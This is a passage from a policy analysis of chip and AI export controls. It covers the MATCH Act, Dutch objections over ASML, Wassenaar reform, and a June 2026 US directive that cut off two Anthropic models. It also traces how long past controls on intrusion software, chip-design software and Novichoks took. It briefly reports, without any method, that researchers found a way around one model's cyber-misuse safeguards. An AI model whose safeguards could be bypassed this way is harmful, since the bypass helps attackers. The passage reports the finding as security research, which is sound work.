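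The original bill gave allies only 150 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Lewis objected to that deadline at CEPA, noting that governments took almost three years to negotiate Wassenaar. Even 240 days is shorter than the nine months between a successful Wassenaar proposal's submission and the plenary, and allies would also have to change their national laws in that time.

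MATCH could meet such a deadline because it does not depend on agreement. American agencies would decide which equipment was critical, and allies could either adopt equivalent controls or see Washington impose its own. This design is much faster than CoCom's because no ally would have a veto, but it would use American leverage without the joint decisions that gave CoCom's members a say in what they were enforcing.

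### The Dutch objections

The MATCH Act would affect the Netherlands more than any other ally. The largest Dutch company, ASML, makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the company might be unable to do business in China at all if the bill passed. JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because of the bill (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

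The Dutch government's main argument is sovereignty, and Sjoerdsma insists that the Netherlands decides its own export control policy. Dutch ministers had already lobbied in Washington in June, their second trip in a short period according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The same month, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, hoping to persuade Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions. In December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports.

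ASML could also be unable to obey both governments. Just Security notes that in April 2026 China issued regulations that let it bar companies operating there from complying with foreign rules it considers unjustified. If the Netherlands adopted matching controls, ASML would be following Dutch law, and China would have less basis for using those regulations against it. This is a reasonable argument for coordination, but China could still retaliate in other ways.

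The dispute exposes a weakness in the case for a smaller regime. The Netherlands is a NATO ally and a founding member of CoCom, and it has restricted some chipmaking exports at American request, so it would clearly count as a like-minded producer. Yet in a new consensus regime, it could block the controls that the United States most wants. The group could not leave it out either, because a regime for chipmaking tools would achieve little if it did not cover ASML. The larger a country's share of the market, the more reason it has to object and the more the other members need its consent.

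### Where the bills stand

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced both bills on 22 April 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). MATCH's Senate companion, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

Supporters now want to attach MATCH to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass by the end of the year. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of bills on chip exports to China to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). But Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considers MATCH too broad and says it may slip to next year if Congress cannot amend it in time (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*,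 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had said the week before that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

As of 8 December 2026, MATCH was not law, and its deadline and scope could still change. If it does not pass in December, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. The new Democratic majorities would not necessarily stop it, because it already has support in both parties. Gallego himself expects Congress to keep restricting advanced chip technology for China.

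### "Wassenaar minus one"

European and American officials have also discussed a less ambitious idea: keeping most of Wassenaar's members and working around Russia. CSIS traces the debate over this "Wassenaar minus one" to a US-EU meeting in January 2024. Some companies that wanted common rules supported the idea. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering firms in Germany and elsewhere in Europe, urged Wassenaar members to implement agreed proposals even if Russia vetoed them. CSIS sets out three ways to proceed.

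Members could try to expel Russia, but they would need its consent. CSIS adds that the attempt might alienate other members and leave the regime "minus several". It finds few precedents for expulsions from multilateral bodies. One of the closest came in 2016, when Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, suspended Venezuela indefinitely.

Like-minded producers could instead abandon Wassenaar and found a new regime. But many countries' export laws rely on Wassenaar's lists, so dissolving it could leave gaps in those laws. Wolf and Weinstein would avoid this problem by keeping the old regimes, but their plan would still face political resistance. CSIS reports that European allies fear a new group would openly target China and damage their trade with it. The allies also want to be sure that the controls would not mainly benefit American companies.

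The third possibility is to leave Wassenaar as it is and link national licensing systems, as the United States began to do in September 2024 with a licence exception for countries that have equivalent controls. This requires no new institution or unanimous vote, and CSIS reports that experts regard it as the future of export controls. Its weakness is that each government must choose to adopt the matching control. The United States and its partners also need to know which companies make the technology, or they may leave out an important supplier. CSIS expects that Washington may go back to imposing its rules on foreign companies unilaterally if too few partners adopt matching controls.

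## The case for acting nationally first

One view is that a state that holds a chokepoint, meaning a position others must go through to get a technology, should impose its own control at once and let other states follow. This makes unilateral American rules the starting point, whereas CSIS treats them as a possible fallback. The United States has taken this approach to AI since 2022, so there are results to judge.

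The argument starts from how much AI can change while a new control is being adopted. In the best case described earlier, an American idea takes 30 months to become EU law through Wassenaar. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, cite tests in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had AI models attempt a simulated attack on a company's network. Within 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack.

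The argument also depends on how concentrated AI development is. A few firms in the United States and China make the most capable models, and the two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this concentration with the financial messaging networks studied by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that a state at the hub of a network can cut others off from it. Washington has a stronger position in chips than in models, because China also makes some of the most capable models. The US foreign direct product rule applies to many chips that foreign companies make.

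Finally, a national rule gives allies something to match. An ally that wants to help can adopt a definition and threshold already in force, knowing that its exporters will not be the only ones losing sales. The United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment, according to American Action Forum (2026).

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

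On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China without needing any other government's agreement. It used an interim final rule, which an agency can bring into force before it has considered public comments.

A year later the bureau rewrote the controls to close loopholes and cover more products and countries, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published the main revision on 25 October, put it into force on 17 November and accepted comments until 18 December. American officials had imposed a new control, found its weaknesses and amended it in roughly the time between two Wassenaar plenaries.

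Some gaps stayed open much longer. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reported that the bureau still had to issue guidance on this in May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained such chips through their operations in countries like Malaysia. The rules also did not prevent Chinese companies from renting the chips in someone else's data centre.

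### The June 2026 directive

The fastest American control on AI applied to models. On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work.

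Researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to export either model to any country or to give any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not specify the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

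*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get a working cyber weapon out of Fable 5, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

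In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models and all succeeded. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On that evidence, the control would have struggled to meet Wassenaar's foreign availability criterion, because a foreign buyer could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

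The Amazon report was weak evidence for an emergency order, but the wider concern about these models had a better basis. In July, British and American government testers set AI models 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, ran code of their choosing in about 20 of the tasks. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 failed to do this in any of them, so American companies had a lead worth protecting.

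Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. On 26 June Lutnick sent his second letter, which let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

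The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models.

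Whatever its merits as an export control, the directive therefore gave the government leverage over developers. An executive order of 2 June had asked them to voluntarily show the government their frontier models up to 30 days before release. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that process.

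### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, under a regulation on military intelligence, lets officials tell a company it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or certain other countries.

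Officials use the second power by sending an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public notice or comment. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter beforehand and that the law did not require them to. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

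Lawyers doubted that either power extended that far. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog noted that the military intelligence regulation covers named countries, while the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. Lutnick also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. The essay suggested that Anthropic might avoid the controls altogether under an exception for software that is already widely available.

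A more basic problem is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send requests to the company's servers and get answers back. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that this kind of remote use was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring some of it under control, which it would not have needed to do if the department already had the power. Export rules assume that one party transfers an identifiable item to another, as Tech Policy Press observed, but an online model is a service that people can use from anywhere at any time.

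Rozenshtein nevertheless finds the legal basis plausible. The best fit would be a control on the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so this control would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have shut out the company's foreign staff, including some of the researchers it needed to fix the safeguards.

No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The department could therefore try the same method again. House members of both parties had warned about that precedent in an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

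### Allies cut off without notice

The directive did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. Leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met in France within days, and the cut-off overshadowed their discussion of AI. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, called Europe a trusted partner. The Commission accepted that powerful AI might justify restrictions but said they should not discriminate against trusted partners, according to *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU was preparing to join the American-led Pax Silica group when the order came.

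Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France thought it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and said France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. He also led talks on giving allies access through trusted partners (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). The 26 June exemption used the same idea, but only for American organisations.

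Other Europeans drew broader conclusions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to team up with middle powers such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain (Fortune (2026)). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) described the episode as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

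The order also did more immediate harm, because allies were using these models to defend their networks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. CEPA argued that the order, which was meant to stop attackers, had hurt defenders and helped Chinese competitors.

A commentary from the privacy association IAPP disputes that Washington was targeting Europe. Americans lost access to the models too, and the commentary suggests that officials restricted all foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool they had. That is probably right about their motives, but officials who use the quickest available tool also have to accept its scope, which is a reason not to act in haste.

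The government's security reasons were harder to trust because of its dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable cyber capabilities. An ally deciding whether to follow an American control would want to know that it addressed a general danger rather than one company's conduct.

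Allies had no public rule to match. The government did not publish the letter, which covered two products from one company, or announce criteria that other states could write into their own laws. Few allies had a comparable model to control.

In the longer term, using a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to build alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe later paid for its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski do not expect most countries to keep pace with the leaders in training models, so a similar move away from American AI would be slow and incomplete. But each ally that succeeds will weaken the chokepoint that makes national action effective.

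### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026, five months after the directive, the Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule targeting Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. The rule took effect three days later. Its purpose, according to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to keep these companies from using American chips to train advanced models.

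Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100 chip rates just under 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Data centres networked to work as a single facility count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

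The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the limit. Operators that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

This design avoids much of the legal trouble of the June directive. The licence requirement applies to the chips, so the bureau does not have to treat every use of a remote computer as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) finds that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn the bureau's old position on cloud computing. However, Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier deployments open to challenge.

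The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore supply its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Even if American companies are less likely to divert chips, other governments may suspect that the exemption protects American business.

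Singapore takes part in Pax Silica but does not consider itself bound by unilateral controls. The Commerce Department now says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements. The United States can use these measures to put pressure on Singapore, but it cannot appeal to a standard set by an export control regime.

The November rule would be much easier for an ally to match than the June letter, because it has a public text, a numerical limit and a comment period. But it took far longer to produce.

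### Slow rule-making at home

After the first chip controls of October 2022, the bureau took four years to close the gap on rented chips.

A change of policy caused part of the delay. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Joe Biden's worldwide framework for chips and model weights, and promised a replacement. Officials sent a draft to other agencies for review on 26 February 2026. It would have required American approval for almost all AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). For exports of 200,000 chips or more, the administration considered requiring foreign governments to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

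The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine dominance in AI with national security (Freifeld (2026)). Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that an administration official described the discussions as preliminary. The November rule replaced Biden's framework 18 months after the promise to do so. The bureau stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unheard of.

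| American measure | Time in preparation | Time to take effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised chip controls, October 2023 | About 12 months after the first controls | 23 days from publication | Later amended |
| Draft on worldwide chip permits, February 2026 | 9 months after the promised replacement | Never took effect | Withdrawn after 15 days |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 3 days after the models' release | Hours | Lifted after 18 days |
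| Remote access rule, November 2026 | 18 months after the promised replacement | 3 days from release | In force |

No foreign government could block the November rule, yet it took almost 19 months, the minimum a Wassenaar proposal needs to get from first discussion in Washington to the plenary. The comparison makes Wassenaar look better than it should, since many members would have rejected a control aimed at Chinese companies. Still, a government that does not need foreign consent can be slow to decide if its own officials disagree.

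Governments can also lose interest in restricting exports. As of July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures quoted by S&P Global. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had also relaxed the licensing policy for some chip exports to China in January. Allies that follow a national control have no say in such changes and may end up enforcing stricter rules than the country they followed.

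### A narrower control, prepared in advance

The best answer to critics who cite the failures of June is that officials had improvised. Governments could decide in advance which capabilities would trigger a control, which countries would be exempt and how much notice users would get. They could then act quickly without cutting off their allies.

Mayer Brown suggests that, under existing American rules, officials could identify the technical features that worry them and then publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category of the national list. Every developer would then know what triggers a licence requirement. Rozenshtein wants Congress to go further and create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so under a fair and transparent procedure set by law.

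Such a control could have avoided much of the damage. The exemption of 26 June shows that officials can draw up a list of trusted partners within two weeks, and they could have prepared one that included allied organisations before the models came out. A published standard would also have made it harder to single out one company.

But a well-drafted rule would not have been enough on 12 June. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it might have had to shut everything down even if the order had exempted all of NATO. A narrow control works only if companies can already verify who their customers are, which also takes preparation.

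Officials would also need a way to judge when a bypass is serious. After the episode, Anthropic noted that neither the industry nor governments had an agreed standard, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it. On the first measure, the Amazon technique would have scored low if Anthropic's tests were sound. However, the draft is voluntary, and companies would be helping to write the test for restricting their own products.

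The bureau has shown limited enthusiasm for this kind of preparation. Kessler expects more rules on the release of frontier models, but he told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". If American officials wrote criteria in advance, they could show them to allies before an emergency, and the allies could prepare matching controls.

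## How long new categories took when nobody set out to block them

The three camps disagree about why the regimes are slow. Supporters of the existing regimes assume that consensus works tolerably well unless a member abuses it, while advocates of a smaller regime or of national action think it is too slow even without abuse. One way to test these views is to measure how long new categories took to go from first proposal to agreement, and then to enforcement in national law, when no member was determined to stop them.

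Official documents give most of the dates of agreement and enforcement. Proposal dates are harder to establish because Wassenaar members keep their proposals confidential. But proposals are usually due in March, so a control adopted in December has normally spent at least nine months in negotiation.

### Surveillance tools, 2011 to 2013

After the Arab Spring of 2011, journalists and campaigners reported that European, American and Israeli companies had sold surveillance technology to governments in the Middle East and North Africa. Security forces in countries such as Bahrain, Libya and Syria had allegedly used it in human rights abuses. *Export Controls, Human Security and Cyber-Surveillance Technology* (Bromley, 2017) describes the Wassenaar controls as partly a response to these reports.

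Members began in December 2012 by adding IMSI catchers, which imitate mobile phone masts to identify and monitor nearby phones. At the plenary of 3 and 4 December 2013 they added two more categories. France had proposed one for systems that monitor internet traffic, and Britain one for "offensive cyber tools", according to Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*. The London campaign group cautiously welcomed the result after two years of campaigning.

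Governments therefore went from public scandal to new list entries in under three years, and the formal negotiation may have taken only nine months. This was quick for a group of 41 governments that included Russia. Some of these products had already needed licences because they used encryption, but members had never listed them as surveillance tools.

### A definition that caught the defenders

The French proposal produced a narrow entry. A system needs a licence only if it works on a network as large as a national operator's, extracts and indexes people's messages and metadata, searches the results by personal identifiers, and maps who is in contact with whom. Privacy International feared that the entry would miss some of the systems that worried it most.

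The British proposal led to a much broader definition, that of "intrusion software". This is software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat the defences of a computer or phone. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the way a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Members listed the equipment and software used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

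The difficulty is that people who defend computers use the same techniques as people who attack them. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to simulate an attack on its network, needs tools that get past the network's defences. A researcher who discovers a software flaw often writes code that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and sends the maker an explanation. If the maker is abroad, the researcher has arguably exported technology for developing intrusion software. Ruohonen and Kimppa point out in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) that the control implicitly extended to software vulnerabilities and exploits, which governments had not previously regulated.

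The digital rights group Access Now observed that other entries in the computer section of the list often use performance figures. A manufacturer can measure a computer and compare the result with the limit. There is no similar measurement for whether a programmer "specially designed" a tool to work with intrusion software. Access Now still concluded from sales brochures and technical documents that both 2013 controls applied only to a narrow subset of systems.

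Part of the problem was that campaigners objected to spyware because of who was buying it and what they did with it, while a list entry describes the product. Spyware that a secret police force uses against dissidents may work much like the software that a security firm uses to test a bank's systems.

Within days of the plenary, Privacy International warned that the definitions were too broad and could catch more products than intended unless members added clarifications, which they did four years later.

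### The American proposal of May 2015

Members are supposed to enact list changes as soon as possible. The EU added the surveillance entries to its list in December 2014, a year after the plenary. The United States was often faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) put the previous year's changes into American law on 20 June 2013, about six months after members agreed to them.

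This time the bureau took more than 17 months to publish even a proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), which appeared in the Federal Register on 20 May 2015. Officials consulted companies about the rule, although American law did not require it. They asked whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research and how many more licences companies would need, including for sharing technology with foreign employees.

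The draft confirmed some of the researchers' fears. The bureau said the controls covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, as well as certain penetration testing products. Exporters would need a licence for every destination but Canada, and almost no licence exceptions would apply. Officials would normally refuse licences for products with "zero-day" capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit flaws still unknown to the software's maker. They could also ask an applicant for parts of the source code.

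The bureau received almost 300 comments, which it later grouped into three complaints in *Information Security Controls: Cybersecurity Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). Many commenters wrote that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the intended products. Many objected to the burden on legitimate trade in security tools, and many warned that the control on technology could cripple research. Members of Congress and academics also raised concerns.

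The European experience suggests that the agreed wording was flawed but usable. According to figures Bromley cites, 17 EU countries had issued 317 licences for the three kinds of surveillance technology since the start of 2014 and refused 14. Companies that sold spyware to governments knew that the control applied to them and were applying for licences. Some specialists argued that the wording would have little effect on research if officials applied it properly. The licence figures cannot settle that argument, because they leave out any researchers who did not report a flaw abroad for fear of breaking the law.

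The United States had also made the control stricter than Wassenaar required. It could have accepted the imperfect definition and exempted most trade with allies, which is close to what it eventually did.

### Correcting an entry that members had already agreed

The United States abandoned the draft and in early 2016 decided to renegotiate the entry. This again required consensus, and other members resisted its amendments that year, accepting only minor changes. EU countries already had the 2013 text in force, so they had less reason to hurry. Under consensus, correcting a badly worded control is as hard as adopting a new one, because any member content with the old text can block the change.

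The second attempt succeeded. In December 2017 members made three significant changes:

- They narrowed the entries for equipment and software to tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, which better describes malicious use.
- They exempted technology that people exchange when they report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
- They exempted products that only provide basic software updates and upgrades.

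The bureau published its rule on 21 October 2021, almost four years later. It combined the new wording with a licence exception that lets companies export these items to most destinations without applying for one. The exception does not cover sales to many government users in countries of concern, or any sale in which the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission. American officials thus restricted exports by user and use, which the definition alone could not do. The rule was due to take effect on 19 January 2022, but the bureau postponed it to 7 March, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022).

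The United States began enforcing the control 99 months after members first agreed to it. About 21 of those months passed between the decision to renegotiate and the agreement of December 2017. American officials spent the other 78 drafting, consulting and redrafting. No foreign government was delaying them after 2017, since every member had accepted the new text.

The French entry on internet monitoring was also delayed. It attracted far fewer comments, and Bromley found little debate or confusion about it, but the bureau had put it in the same draft as intrusion software and did not enact it separately. American companies therefore did not face a control that had applied to their European competitors since 2014, though other rules, such as the one on encryption, could still apply to their products.

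Some countries had no such gap. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that Israel's export control law refers to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated", so new entries apply there immediately. Israel has never been a member but has leading makers of surveillance technology. On paper, it controlled intrusion software eight years before the United States, which had helped agree the entry.

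### Design software for a new kind of transistor

A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current flowing through a channel. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely. This improves its control of the current and lets manufacturers make smaller and faster chips, at what the industry calls 3 nanometres and below. In December 2021, Wassenaar members agreed to control exports of some of the specialised software that engineers use to design such chips.

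The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in a press release that all 42 members joined the consensus. They included Russia, which invaded Ukraine two months later, and a run of blocked additions followed. The negotiation took nine months if a member submitted the proposal in March 2021, or 21 months if members had carried it over from the cancelled meetings of 2020. In the second case, the pandemic accounted for a year of the total.

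The Bureau of Industry and Security published the American rule, *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), on 15 August 2022. Its control on design software took effect on 14 October, about ten months after the plenary, though people often give the August date as the date of enactment.

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers emerging technologies, partly explains the speed. The bureau decided that four of the items agreed in December 2021 qualified under it and enacted them before the rest. The rule for those four still took eight months to appear, two months longer than the routine changes of 2012.

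The drafters could also refer to a physical feature. An engineer can establish whether a transistor's gate surrounds its channel, whereas "defeating protective countermeasures" describes a purpose that many programs share. The entry also requires the software to be specially designed either to turn a description of a circuit's logic into the layout a factory needs, or to optimise the circuit's power use or timing.

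The other three items suggest further reasons for quick agreement. Two were materials for high-power electronics, gallium oxide and diamond, which drafters could add to existing entries for similar materials. The third was technology for engines that use pressure gain combustion, which burns fuel more efficiently. The bureau had not identified any engine in production that used this kind of combustion, so few companies would lose sales.

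The definition of design software was not settled either. Companies sell this software in modules, and its features determine which transistors it suits. The bureau admitted that it could be hard to tell which programs were "specially designed" for gate-all-around transistors, because those features may be trade secrets. It gave the industry 30 days to suggest which features to look for, and said the answers might inform future Wassenaar proposals.

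As with intrusion software, members had agreed a text before anyone could say exactly what it covered. But this time the United States set a date for enforcement while it asked for comments. It also allowed licence exceptions, including one for exports to trusted countries, so the uncertain definition burdened companies less than the 2015 draft would have.

### Novichoks

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. On 4 March 2018, attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain. It also poisoned his daughter and two police officers. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after spraying her wrists with a Novichok from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

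Governments then changed two lists. One belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members. The strictest of its three schedules, Schedule 1, covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, and members must declare facilities that make them and accept inspections. The other list is the Australia Group's, which controls exports of precursors, the ingredients for making chemical weapons. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, reconstruct how the treaty changed:

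| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding two families of Novichoks |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits a rival proposal with five parts |
| 14 January 2019 | The treaty's executive council recommends the Western proposal by consensus |
| 25 February 2019 | The council declines to recommend the Russian proposal |
| April 2019 | Russia formally objects to the Western proposal |
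| September 2019 | Russia drops the disputed fifth part of its own proposal |
| 27 November 2019 | All treaty members meet and adopt both proposals by consensus |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes enter into force |

A note by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, OPCW (2019), confirms the last two dates. The formal process took 13 months from proposal to adoption and 19 months from proposal to entry into force. These were the first changes to the schedules. Individual countries could take longer. Canada had co-sponsored the proposal, but the changes came into force there on 5 February 2021, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021).

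The attack had created the political will, and the chemistry made the drafting easier because chemists can define a family of molecules by its structure. The treaty organisation's scientific advisers also reportedly found no peaceful use for Novichoks, so there was no group to protect like the security researchers in the intrusion software case. In August 2019, three months before treaty members adopted the text, the US Commerce Department asked companies how the additions would affect them. With intrusion software, it had asked after the agreement.

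The treaty's procedure also mattered. Russia had 90 days to object to the council's recommendation, and its objection sent the question to the annual conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The Western sponsors insisted on separate votes on the two proposals. Russia could delay the Western proposal but could not be sure of stopping it. Russia also had something to gain from a deal, because it wanted its own additions, including two families of chemicals that the United States had once studied as weapons.

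Bargaining left a gap in the coverage. One entry from the Russian proposal lists a single Novichok, although chemists could make close relatives of it. Costanzi and Koblentz recommended adding that whole family and another family that both proposals had omitted. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, since the treaty bans using any toxic chemical to harm people. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, questioned whether the amendment had solved the deeper problem of compliance or only hidden it for a time.

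The Australia Group followed soon afterwards. Its participants met in Bratislava on 6 February 2020 and then agreed to control Novichok precursors, and the chair announced the decision on 28 February (Australia Group (2020)). The decision added 24 chemicals, according to Costanzi Research's *Australia Group Update*. The United States enacted it on 17 June, less than four months after the announcement, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020).

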